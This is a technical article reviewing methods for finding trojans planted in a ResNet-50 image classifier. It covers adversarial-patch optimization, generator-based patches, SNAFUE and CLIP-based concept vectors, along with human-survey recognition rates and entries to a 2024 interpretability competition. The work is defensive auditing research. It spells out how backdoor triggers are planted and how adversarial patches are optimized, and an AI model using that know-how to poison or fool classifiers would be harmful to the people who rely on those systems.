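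Their method looks for the patch $\hat{p}$ with the lowest average loss over photographs $x$, positions $l$ and transformations $t$ such as rotation and scaling:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, l,\, t}\Big[ L_c\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big) \Big]$$

The function $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph at position $l$. The average can't be computed exactly, so the program estimates it. At each step, it draws a batch of photographs, pastes the patch into each at a random position, angle and size, and adjusts the patch's pixels to lower the loss over the batch. A detail that helps only at one position or against one background lowers the average loss only slightly.

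Brown and colleagues believe the patches work because ImageNet photographs often contain several objects but have only one label. A classifier must therefore learn which object is most salient, and the search finds patterns that are more salient to the network than any real object. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the patch.

A patch trojan is effectively an adversarial patch that the attacker chose first and then taught to the network. During the poisoned training, a clownfish covering 8% of the photograph overrode everything else in it. A search for an "albatross" patch could in principle end at a clownfish, but it starts from random pixels, and many other patterns that mean nothing to people may raise the probability of "albatross" nearly as much. Casper and colleagues added a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels,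 to steer the search away from the noisier patterns.

TABOR and the patch methods have an advantage on trojans that need a source class, because they work on top of photographs. A patch for "orangutan" has to supply only the green star, since the wallet is already in the photograph. A feature-visualization tool would have to draw a wallet with a star on it, but an image of an orangutan also raises the logit and is presumably easier to find.

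### Patches from an image generator

In a robust feature-level adversary (RFLA), an image generator produces the patch, and the gradients adjust the generator instead of the pixels. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method using BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that produces images of ImageNet classes. During BigGAN's training, one network (the generator) turned random numbers into images while another (the discriminator) learned to tell those images from photographs, and the generator learned to produce images that the discriminator classified as photographs.

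The generator builds an image through a series of layers. The program lets it start on an image, adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the latent at one of the inner layers, and runs the remaining layers to get a patch $G(\delta)$. It then pastes the patch into photographs and adjusts $\delta$ to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, l,\, t}\Big[ L_c\big(A(G(\delta), x, l, t)\big) \Big] + \lambda\, TV\big(G(\delta)\big)$$

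where $TV$ is the total variation. This is Brown and colleagues' objective with $G(\delta)$ in place of $p$ and a smoothness penalty added. Casper and colleagues got better patches when they also slightly perturbed the generator's input. The random transformations in the 2021 experiments included changes of colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective.

The perturbation acts on activations that correspond to parts and textures of objects, so a small change in $\delta$ changes the patch in ways a person can describe. In the 2021 comparison on an ordinary ResNet-50, Casper and colleagues made patches that cause the network to label bees as flies. The pixel-level patch showed fine-grained patterns and no coherent object, while the generator's patch showed coloured circles. Pixel-level patches were also the least effective of the seven versions compared. When they printed ten of their best generator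 patches and photographed them beside nine everyday objects, the network's mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half the confidence with digital pasting, so the patches don't depend on exact pixel values.

A search for "cicada" patches could simply produce a picture of a cicada, which would be useless to an auditor. The patch's small size limits this. In the 2021 tests, resized photographs of the target class, used as patches covering one sixteenth of the image, gave the target class an average confidence of only 0.0024. Casper and colleagues also designed optional "disguise" penalties, which favour patches that the discriminator rates as realistic and that a second classifier confidently assigns to a class other than the target. They left these penalties out when they used the patches to interpret a network, and they describe the patches in the trojan experiment only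 as optimized "under transformation and regularization".

For the trojan experiment, Casper and colleagues added a second version, which they call RFLA-Gen (the first is RFLA-Perturb). A perturbation produces one patch, and the next patch requires a new search. RFLA-Gen instead fine-tunes the weights $\theta$ of the generator itself, so that any random input $z$ produces an adversarial patch. They give no formula, but the description amounts to

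$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\, x,\, l,\, t}\Big[ L_c\big(A(G_\theta(z), x, l, t)\big) \Big]$$

plus whatever regularization they used. Once the fine-tuning is done, each new patch costs only one run of the generator, and making 100 candidates and keeping the ten best is cheap.

Casper and colleagues found that the two versions produce visibly different images. Both use the generator's training as the prior, but it probably constrains RFLA-Gen less. In RFLA-Perturb, the later layers still turn activations into image parts as they did when the generator imitated photographs. In RFLA-Gen, fine-tuning can change those layers too, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't reward realism, so the images may stop looking like photographs.

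### SNAFUE: from synthetic patches to photographs

A person may struggle to describe a synthetic patch, and even a patch that looks like a fork may affect the network through a hidden texture. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) therefore uses synthetic patches only as queries. It searches a large collection of photographs for those that affect the network in a similar way and shows them to the auditor. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE to automate copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one natural image into another causes a chosen wrong label.

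For each trojan, the program first makes $M = 10$ synthetic patches of 64 by 64 pixels with RFLA-Perturb, without the disguise penalties. It then takes natural images of the same size from the ImageNet validation set (50,000), TinyImageNet (100,000), and two collections of surfaces, textures and objects, OpenSurfaces (57,500) and Broden (37,953 images beyond its overlap with OpenSurfaces). The images need no labels. Casper and colleagues put the total at $N = 265{,}457$, but the four numbers add up to 245,453. The 2022 list also includes four trojan triggers, which bring the sum to 245,457. This is exactly 20,000 below the stated total, so one of the published numbers is probably a misprint.

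The program passes each natural image and each synthetic patch through the trojaned network without a background photograph. It records the penultimate activations as an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The natural images' embeddings form a matrix $U$ with one row per image, and the synthetic patches' embeddings form a matrix $V$ with ten rows. $U$ stays the same for all twelve trojans, so the program must recompute only $V$ for each one.

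Two sets of weights then adjust $V$. The first set gives less influence to neurons whose activation varies a lot among the ten synthetic patches:

$$w_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } cv_j > 1 \\ 1 - cv_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad cv_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $j$'s activation over the ten patches, $cv_j$ is the coefficient of variation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second set is meant to give more influence to the patches that fool the network best:

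$$h_i = \frac{\delta_i - \delta_{\min}}{\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}}$$

where $\delta_i$ is now the average rise in the target class's probability when the program pastes patch $i$ into photographs, with negative values set to zero. The program multiplies each entry $V_{ij}$ by $w_j$ and $h_i$.

A made-up example with three patches and three neurons shows what the weights do.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | $\delta_i$ | $h_i$ |
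|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Patch B | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Patch C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 3.46 | | |
| $cv_j$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.73 | | |
| $w_j$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | | |

After weighting, patch A becomes $(0, 0, 0)$, patch B becomes $(4, 1, 0)$ and patch C becomes $(2.4, 0.75, 0)$. Now take two photographs with the embeddings $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 1, 4)$. SNAFUE compares embeddings by cosine similarity,

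$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which for activations like these runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions). A photograph's score is its highest similarity to any of the synthetic patches. Without the weights, both photographs score 0.997, one because of patch A and the other because of patch B. With the weights, the first scores 1.00 and the second 0.62. The second photograph has lost its high score because only one patch activated neuron 3.

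In the published formulas, $h$ affects only the least successful patch, which becomes a row of zeros and drops out. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so multiplying patch C by 0.5 in the example doesn't change any photograph's score. Unless the code applies $h$ at some other point, all the remaining patches have equal influence on the search.

The neuron weights have a stronger effect, and it may not always be helpful. In the example, neuron 3 was active only in patch B, which was the most successful, and it may be the reason for that success. With ten patches, a neuron that is equally active in $k$ of them and silent in the others has

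$$cv_j = \sqrt{\frac{10\,(10-k)}{9\,k}}$$

which falls below 1 only when $k$ is 6 or more. A neuron that is active in just five of the ten patches gets a weight of zero. If four of ten patches for "albatross" had a clownfish-like look and the other six did not, the weighting would discard any neuron that was active only in the four.

The program takes the 300 natural images with the best similarity scores, leaving out any image for which the target class is already among the network's top ten. It then pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 validation photographs and keeps the ten images that raise the probability of the target class the most. The natural images are 100 by 100 pixels at this stage and the photographs are 256 by 256, so each pasted image covers about 15% of the photograph, nearly twice as much as a planted patch.

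Pasting all 265,457 images into 50 photographs each would take about 13 million runs of the network. The shortlist of 300 reduces this to 15,000. Training each synthetic patch uses 64 batches of 32 pasted photographs, or about 20,000 photographs for all ten patches. Embedding the natural images takes one run per image, done once for the whole experiment.

Leaving out images that the network already associates with the target class makes sense on an ordinary network, because otherwise a search for "cicada" would return photographs of cicadas. On a trojaned network, it could also remove images that contain the trigger. The fork trojan makes the network classify 30.8% of validation photographs that contain a fork as "cicada", and "cicada" is probably among the network's top ten classes for many more. The filter would drop all of these and leave only photographs whose forks hardly set off the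 trojan.

Casper and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, though they don't connect it with the filter. They added the four patch triggers to the collection of natural images that SNAFUE searches, but its ten images included the trigger for only two of the four trojans. The smiley face and clownfish triggers work on any image, so the network might well label a picture of either trigger alone as the target class, and the filter would then remove it. The green star and strawberry triggers work only on images of a wallet or a red wolf, so they should pass the filter. This would account for two misses, but Casper and colleagues don't say which two triggers SNAFUE missed, and the ranking by similarity could also have missed them.

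SNAFUE can't show a feature that is missing from its image collection, so it loses some of the advantage of synthesis. But it needs less from the collection than a saliency method does. To find the strawberry trojan, it needs only a picture of a strawberry, which the ImageNet validation set has, and not a picture of a red wolf with a strawberry on it. The auditor still has to interpret the ten photographs, which may have nothing obvious in common or may share several features (brown fur, green grass, eyes), any of which could be the cause.

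The table lists the nine methods by what the program adjusts and how far its prior restricts the images.

| Method | What the program adjusts | Strength of the prior | Use of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Mask and pattern | Strong on size and shape, weak on content | Backgrounds |
| Fourier, target logit | Wave coefficients | Weak | None |
| Fourier, inner neurons | Wave coefficients | Weak | Only to choose the neurons |
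| CPPN, target logit | Weights of a small drawing network | Moderate, favours smooth shapes | None |
| CPPN, inner neurons | Weights of a small drawing network | Moderate, favours smooth shapes | Only to choose the neurons |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels of the patch | Weak | Backgrounds |
| RFLA-Perturb | Latents of an image generator | Strong | Backgrounds and the generator's training |
| RFLA-Gen | Weights of an image generator | Strong at first, looser after fine-tuning | Backgrounds and the generator's training |
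| SNAFUE | Latents of an image generator, then a choice among photographs | Strongest, since every result is a natural image | Backgrounds, the generator's training and the results themselves |

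## How often people found the planted triggers

People picked the true trigger from eight options 47% of the time when they saw images from RFLA-Perturb, the best single tool, and 49% of the time when they saw images from all nine tools together. Casper and colleagues conclude that even with the best tools, people succeeded less than half the time. Both figures are averages over twelve trojans, and success varied widely among them. With images from all nine tools, 96% of participants found the sandwich trigger and 4% found the elephant skin trigger.

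The first table gives the recognition rates by type of trojan, in percent. Random guessing would give 12.5%. The last column shows the averages that Casper and colleagues published, and the other columns are calculated from their results for single trojans, which are in the second table.

| Images from | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |
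| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| CPPN, target logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, target logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |

| Trigger | TABOR | Fourier, inner | Fourier, target | CPPN, inner | CPPN, target | Adv. patch | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | All nine |
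|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 12 | 3 | 12 | 31 | 97 | 26 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 70 |
| Clownfish | 15 | 24 | 19 | 64 | 75 | 54 | 93 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
| Green star | 4 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 73 | 63 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Strawberry | 47 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 49 | 10 | 69 | 9 | 35 |
| Jaguar | 28 | 30 | 35 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Elephant skin | 32 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
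| Jellybeans | 45 | 26 | 14 | 18 | 1 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wood grain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| Fork | 1 | 6 | 10 | 39 | 83 | 90 | 98 | 1 | 71 | 88 |
| Apple | 8 | 6 | 4 | 47 | 69 | 1 | 61 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| Sandwich | 12 | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Donut | 13 | 7 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 | 45 |

For each of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, at least one tool led 69% or more of its participants to the right answer. No tool reached 50% on any style trojan. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which trojans the researchers chose. Without the style trojans, the images from all nine tools score 70%. If the set had eight style trojans and two of each other type, with the same success rate on each type, they would score 28%.

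### How much of this is guessing

If nobody recognized anything and everyone picked one of the eight options at random, the number of correct answers out of 100 would average 12.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8}} \approx 3.3$$

If people only guessed, about 95% of these surveys would give a result between 6% and 19%, so a single result must be above 19% to be good evidence that the images helped. Nine tools tested on twelve trojans gave 108 results. Guessing would put two or three of them above 19% and about one below 6%, but 48 were above 19% and 26 were below 6%.

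The 48 high results show that the images often helped, but some of the people behind them were just lucky. The usual correction assumes that a share $r$ of participants recognize the trigger and that the others guess evenly among the eight options. The share $p$ who answer correctly is then

$$p = r + \frac{1-r}{8} \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{8p - 1}{7}$$

For $p = 0.49$ this gives $r = 0.42$, and for RFLA-Perturb's 47% it gives 39%.

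The 26 low results show that people who don't recognize the trigger don't guess evenly. None of the 100 people who saw the target-logit CPPN images for wood grain picked wood grain. If people guessed evenly among the options, that would happen in about one in 630,000 surveys. The formula gives a recognition rate of −14% for this result. Presumably the images looked more like one of the wrong options.

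An image can also resemble the right answer by chance. Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with TABOR on some of the style trojans. They describe its images as essentially random noise, yet 45% of participants correctly picked jellybeans, 32% elephant skin and 28% jaguar. TABOR has the highest average of all ten surveys on style trojans and nearly the lowest on natural features. It would be odd for a tool to recover the style triggers, which defeated every other tool, but miss a natural feature such as the fork.

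To allow for uneven guessing, one can replace the 1/8 by $g$, the share of the guessers who happen to pick the right option:

$$r = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

TABOR's result for jellybeans suggests that $g$ can be as high as 45%, if nobody saw jellybeans in the noise. With $g$ at 45%, a result of 97% still means that 95% of people recognized the trigger, but a result of 61% means that only 29% did, compared with 55% under the even-guessing formula. So the objection that multiple choice inflates success applies most strongly to the middling results. Ten of the 108 results are 86% or higher, and uneven guessing can't explain most of those away.

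One of the ten may still depend heavily on the answer list. Adversarial patches scored 90% on the fork but 1%, 3% and 6% on the other three natural features. The alternatives to "fork" were easy to rule out, so a few parallel stripes in a noisy patch might have been enough for people to choose it.

### Would experts have done better?

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, pointed out to Casper that the survey didn't explain how the tools work, and suggested that someone who knew what a tool was meant to show might read its images better. Casper agreed that this was an important gap and thought the paper should have listed it as a limitation.

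Casper gave the fork trojan as an example. RFLA-Gen's images for it looked to him like a pile of spaghetti in front of a grey background with stripes like the tines of a fork. Participants mostly answered "bowl", and 1% answered "fork". Casper said he would probably have picked the fork, because he knows that stripes tend to have a strong effect on the feature detectors inside networks, but he added that he might be speculating too much. He also knew the answer when he looked, so his reading is weak evidence.

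Casper had also shown some patch-trojan images to colleagues and to Filan, and remembered that people usually got about two out of four. Survey participants did about as well on patch trojans with the better tools (42% to 62%), though nobody recorded the quiz properly. Casper described the published rates as "a probable floor, at least on average." That seems fair for experts who take the same multiple-choice test. The rates may not be a floor for experts who have to name the trigger without a list, because the experiment doesn't measure how much the list or expertise helps.

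The participants were English-speaking adults who did paid tasks on an online platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Casper thought people from places where forks are less common might be slower to see one in a vague shape, but he wasn't much worried because the triggers were all ordinary things.

### What separated the better tools from the worse ones

Casper and colleagues found no convincing evidence that TABOR or either Fourier version worked, which fits the averages on the eight non-style trojans, 14% for TABOR and 9% and 11% for the Fourier versions. Casper and colleagues note that TABOR's inventors had also found larger and more complex triggers difficult. The exception is TABOR's 47% on the strawberry, which the paper doesn't discuss. This may be a real success, because the strawberry is a small local patch, the kind of trigger TABOR looks for, but reddish noise could also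 have produced it.

The target-logit CPPN tool maximizes the same logit of the same network as the Fourier version and differs mainly in how it represents the image. It scored 97% on the smiley face and 83% on the fork, while the Fourier version scored 12% and 10%, respectively. So the information about these triggers was available from the logit, but the Fourier version failed to turn it into a picture that people could read.

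Filan questioned the whole approach. He thought it would be strange if a tool that synthesizes a "dog" returned a planted trigger, since the usual way to get the label "dog" is a picture of a dog. Synthesizing images for "bullfrog" did reproduce the planted smiley face almost perfectly, but the smiley face was probably on a large share of the images labelled "bullfrog" during fine-tuning. If a flaw appeared in a much smaller share of its class, the synthesized images might well show the class's ordinary features instead, and the experiment didn't test such a case.

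Casper and colleagues also conclude that visualizing inner neurons was less effective than visualizing the target logit. The data can't show a difference for the Fourier versions, because both are at the level of guessing. For CPPN, the inner version averages 24% and the target version 37%, but the target version is clearly ahead on only four trojans (the smiley face, the green star, the fork and the apple), and the inner version is slightly ahead on five. The data give only weak support to the researchers' explanation that a network recognizes a trigger through many neurons at once. Failed runs and the way they chose the neurons may also have lowered the inner version's scores.

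The better tools are RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen, SNAFUE and target-logit CPPN. In his thesis, Casper attributes the success of the best methods to their use of latents, though SNAFUE beat the CPPN tool, which doesn't optimize latents, by only two points. In the interview he gave a more general reason, that the better tools have better priors, such as an image generator that has already learned what photographs look like. But he thought a generator that has learned from a dataset may be little better than the dataset itself at producing something unusual.

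The results by trigger type fit both halves of that argument. The three tools that use an image generator scored between 71% and 80% on natural features but only 29% to 51% on patches. The CPPN tool and adversarial patches did better on patches (62% and 48%) than on natural features (45% and 25%). The smiley emoji and green star patches are flat graphics, which a network that draws smooth shapes can probably produce more easily than a generator of photographs can. SNAFUE, which can show only images from its collection, scored 4% on the green star.

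SNAFUE's results also follow those of RFLA-Perturb closely. SNAFUE did better on only two trojans, the apple and the jaguar, and the correlation between the two tools' results across the twelve trojans is 0.86, compared with 0.29 between RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen. The close match makes sense because SNAFUE uses RFLA-Perturb's patches as queries. If those patches don't contain a strawberry, the search is unlikely to return photographs of strawberries.

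### How far twelve trojans can rank the tools

RFLA-Perturb leads RFLA-Gen by six points, 47% to 42% after rounding. With 100 people in each survey and twelve answers from each person, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points if the answers are treated as independent. On that assumption, RFLA-Perturb is clearly better at these twelve trojans. Its lead may not hold for the other trojans an auditor would look for, because the gap between the tools varies enormously from one trojan to the next. RFLA-Perturb scored 93% on the clownfish and 10% on the strawberry, while RFLA-Gen scored 10% and 69%.

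One can estimate this uncertainty from the twelve differences between the two tools, one for each trojan. Their standard deviation is 46 points, so the standard error of the average difference is

$$\frac{46}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 13$$

points, about twice the difference itself. RFLA-Gen actually won on seven of the twelve trojans. Without the fork, where participants saw a bowl, it would lead by 45% to 43%.

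The coarser ranking is better supported. RFLA-Perturb leads target-logit Fourier visualization by 36 points, with a standard error of 11 by the same method. It leads TABOR by 29 points, with a standard error of 14, and that lead would be wider without TABOR's doubtful successes on styles. These calculations treat the twelve trojans as a random sample, which they are not, and can't account for the use of a single network. This evidence makes it reasonable to prefer a generator-based tool to a Fourier visualization, but not RFLA-Perturb to RFLA-Gen.

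### Why the strongest trojans were the hardest to find

Averaged over the nine separate tools, the recognition rate was 40% for natural-feature trojans, 33% for patches and 14% for styles. People found the natural-feature trojans most often even though they were the least reliable in the network, while the four style trojans were among the most reliable.

Casper and colleagues offered no explanation in 2023 beyond calling style trojans a challenge for future work. In their 2024 report on the competition, Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to interpret such triggers, or that survey participants may find them too hard to recognize. The design of the tools probably matters too. Adversarial patches, both RFLA tools and SNAFUE all use small pasted images, whereas a style changes the whole photograph. A patch with the texture of elephant skin may have little effect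 on a network that learned to respond to an entire picture in that texture, in which case the search wouldn't favor one. This doesn't explain why the four feature-visualization tools failed, since they fill the whole image.

When people saw the images from all nine tools together, they identified the style trojans correctly in 7.5% of 400 answers, well below chance. The images led them to the wrong textures and would mislead an auditor in the same way.

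A higher success rate did not make a trojan easier to find in this network. The type of trigger mattered more, and a real flaw that resembles a style could be very hard to find even if its effect were strong. The style results therefore complicate the objection that planted associations are easier to find than real flaws because they are unusually strong.

The objection still applies to the natural-feature trojans, where the tools did best. Casper told Filan that these results are the most relevant to practical debugging, at least for flaws that come from biased data. He compared the fork with the tennis balls that an ordinary ImageNet classifier learns to associate with dogs. But a large share of the images labelled "cicada" during fine-tuning had a fork in them. If a cue appeared in only a few percent of a class's photographs, a tool would have to pick it out from everything else the network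 has learned about that class. Even if a tool produced an image of a tennis ball next to a dog, the auditor would have to decide whether the ball was part of the problem, which survey participants never had to do.

### Using several tools at once

Casper and colleagues report that combining the tools worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin. The combination led RFLA-Perturb by about one point, less than the standard error of that difference even when counting only the variation among participants. They conclude more broadly that researchers should build a varied set of tools instead of looking for a single best one, because each tool's prior favours different triggers.

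The single results give better support for that conclusion than the combined survey does. Four different tools come first on at least one of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans: target-logit CPPN on the smiley face and the green star, RFLA-Perturb on the clownfish and the fork, SNAFUE on the apple, and RFLA-Gen on the other three. Someone who always knew which tool to trust would have reached 72% over all twelve trojans and 89% over those eight. (Both figures are a little too high, since picking the best of nine noisy results also picks up some luck.)

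The combined survey fell well short of this and didn't beat the best single tool on any of the twelve trojans. It scored 35% on the strawberry and 45% on the donut, where RFLA-Gen alone scored 69% and 86%. Participants presumably had to look through 90 images for each question, most of them useless, without knowing which ten to rely on. They still did much better than people who saw images from only one tool, who scored 29% on average. That comparison is more relevant to an auditor who doesn't know in advance which tool suits the trigger, and it favours running several tools. The experiment doesn't show how to tell which of them has found something.

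## The 2024 competition and its secret trojans

In September 2023 Casper's team invited other researchers to try their own methods on the same trojaned network. The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition ran until 22 March 2024. SaTML is an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the family of classifiers that includes the ResNet-50. The main challenge was to beat 49%, the recognition rate for the images from all nine earlier tools together. Entrants submitted ten machine-made images or pieces of text for each of the twelve trojans, and the organizers showed them to 100 contractors in the same eight-option survey. The best entry would win $4,000. MIT CSAIL's published rules also required code that reproduced the images and barred entries made entirely with other people's code.

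In a second challenge, entrants tried to identify the triggers of the four natural-feature trojans that the team had kept secret. They knew the target classes (lawn mower, drum, coho salmon and punching bag), could use any method, and had one guess per trigger. Everyone who guessed a trigger correctly got a share of $1,000.

The secret trojans were the stricter test in one respect, because entrants couldn't tune a method toward triggers they didn't know. The 2023 paper had already published the other twelve triggers, so an entrant could adjust a method's settings until the images for "albatross" showed a clownfish, and the published rules didn't forbid this.

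The main obstacle in both challenges was that the network had learned a lot about drums besides the planted trigger, so a method that looks for whatever raises the "drum" logit tends to find drums rather than the trigger. The organizers' report featured four entries, each of which dealt with this problem differently.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow, of the company Leap Laboratories, entered a form of feature visualization with a deliberately weak prior. The original version, described in *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023), starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the network assigns every class about the same probability. It then takes 512 steps to raise the target logit, with a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels. Before each step it rescales, rotates and shifts the image at random. It works on the pixels directly, without waves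 or an image generator, so an object that appears in the result probably reflects something in the classifier. However, people may find the images harder to interpret.

To choose the random transformations, Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations on the "goldfish" class of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, and kept the one whose image produced internal activations most like those of real goldfish photographs. This method suits finding flaws that affect a whole class. For example, their image for "academic gown" had a prominent face in it, while the one for "mortarboard" (the flat graduation cap) had only a faint one. They predicted that the network would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was in the picture. The network's accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one.

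A trojan is a different matter, because real photographs of drums don't usually have carrots in them. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the logit tended to hide subtle features such as trojans behind the stronger natural features of the class. For the competition, they therefore replaced the logit with a cosine similarity. They don't give the formula, but a natural reading is the cosine between the penultimate activations $a(x)$ and the weights $w_c$ of the target class. It is related to the logit by

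$$S_c(x) = b_c + \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert a(x) \rVert \cos\big(w_c, a(x)\big)$$

An image can raise the logit just by scaling up the activations, but this doesn't change the cosine. Suppose the "drum" logit depends equally on two neurons, one for drum skins and one for carrots, so that $w_c = (1, 1)$. An image of only a drum, with activations $(10, 0)$, has a logit of 10 and a cosine of 0.71. An image of a drum and a carrot, with activations $(4, 4)$, has a lower logit of 8 but a higher cosine of 1.

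The entry also had a diversity term, which gave a batch of images a better score when they differed, for example when one of ten showed something other than drums. Tagade and Rumbelow said that ordinary class features still dominated many of their images. They thought catching trojans reliably would probably take larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity weight, which could make the method hard to use at scale.

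### TextCAVs

Angus Nicolson's entry produced words instead of images. It builds on concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether a network uses stripes, for example, they collected photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, recorded the activations for both sets in one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The direction that separates the two sets is the vector for "striped". If moving the activations in that direction raises the logit for "zebra", the network's classification of zebras is sensitive to stripes.

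This requires a collection of photographs for every concept. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, get the vector from a word alone, with the help of CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that place a photograph and a fitting description close together in a shared space. The method learns a linear map $h$ from CLIP's space to the classifier's penultimate layer and a second map $g$ in the opposite direction. For a photograph $x$ with CLIP embedding $e(x)$ and classifier activations $a(x)$, the maps should satisfy

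$$h(e(x)) \approx a(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(a(x)) \approx e(x)$$

and the training penalizes the squared errors. A word $t$ has a CLIP embedding but no activations in the classifier, which accepts only images, so this error can't be computed for text. Nicolson and colleagues therefore add a penalty on round trips, which for text requires that $g(h(e(t))) \approx e(t)$.

After training, the vector for a word is $v_t = h(e(t))$. The classifier's sensitivity to the word is the rate at which the target logit changes as the activations move along $v_t$, known as the directional derivative. The logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so the rate is the same wherever one starts:

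$$D_c(t) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{S_c(a + \epsilon v_t) - S_c(a)}{\epsilon} = w_c \cdot v_t$$

Testing a new word takes one run of CLIP's text network and two small multiplications, with no photographs at all.

The words at the top of such a ranking mostly describe the class itself. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues found that the top ten for "cellphone" included "phone", "phone case" and "bluetooth", and the top ten for "albatross" included "gannet" and "seagull". In the trojaned network, "sandwich" would have to compete with all of these. Nicolson's solution was to compute the sensitivities for a clean ImageNet network too and rank the words by the difference:

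$$\Delta_c(t) = D_c^{\text{trojaned}}(t) - D_c^{\text{clean}}(t)$$

In a made-up example, "drumstick" might score 5.1 in the trojaned network and 5.0 in the clean one, while "carrot" scores 1.2 and −0.1. "Drumstick" has the higher sensitivity, but "carrot" ranks first because its scores differ by 1.3, compared with 0.1 for "drumstick".

Nicolson got the candidate words by prompting a language model for words similar to each ImageNet class. A trigger that isn't on the list can't appear in the ranking. Nicolson and colleagues think easy testing remedies this, since a person with a new suspicion can type it in and get an answer at once.

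### FEUD

Hayden Moore, David Shriver and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute entered Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), which has three stages. The first makes an adversarial patch much as Brown and colleagues did, with penalties for noise and low contrast. It also penalizes patches that resemble the target class, to avoid simply producing an image of that class. Moore and Shriver's published code compares the patch with five photographs showing typical features of the class. By default the patch measures 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as the planted patches.

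In the second stage, a captioning program based on CLIP describes the patch in words. In the third stage, a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, redraws the patch as a more realistic picture that fits the caption.

Only the first stage uses the trojaned network. The captioner and the diffusion model add only what they learned in their own training, so they can make a trace of a fork easier to see, but they can also turn meaningless texture into a convincing picture of something irrelevant.

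### RFLA-Gen2

Jieun Yun and colleagues at the Korean university UNIST modified RFLA-Gen, which fine-tunes an image generator until its patches fool the classifier. They added a loss term that discourages patches resembling the target class. After training the generator several times, they picked the most effective patches from all the runs.

Yun and colleagues also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. They reasoned that a trojan changes how the network classifies images from classes that look like the trigger. For example, the fork trojan might make the network label some photographs of spatulas "cicada", which a clean network would not do. "Spatula" would then belong to the set of classes that the trojan has mixed up with "cicada". For natural-feature trojans, they checked whether the trojaned network assigned a generated patch to one of these mixed-up classes. In this example,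 a patch that looks like a spatula would pass, and one that looks like a beetle would presumably fail.

### What the survey participants recognized

RFLA-Gen2 set the new record, so its recognition rate must have been above 49%. The original RFLA-Gen reached 42%, so the changes raised the rate by at least seven points on these twelve trojans. Part of the gain may come from choosing among several training runs, or from knowing the answers while developing the method.

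FEUD came second, with an average of 45% across the trojans. This average is calculated from the result for each trojan in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a U.S. intelligence community research programme. TextCAVs came third and Prototype Generation fourth. Three of the four featured entries therefore fell short of the old record. FEUD also scored slightly below RFLA-Perturb, the best single tool of 2023, which scored 47%.

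The table compares FEUD with the plain adversarial patches of 2023, which resemble its first stage. The captions are shortened.

| Trigger | Target class | FEUD's caption for its patch | Recognition rate, FEUD | Recognition rate, adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | Yellow object with a face | 82% | 26% |
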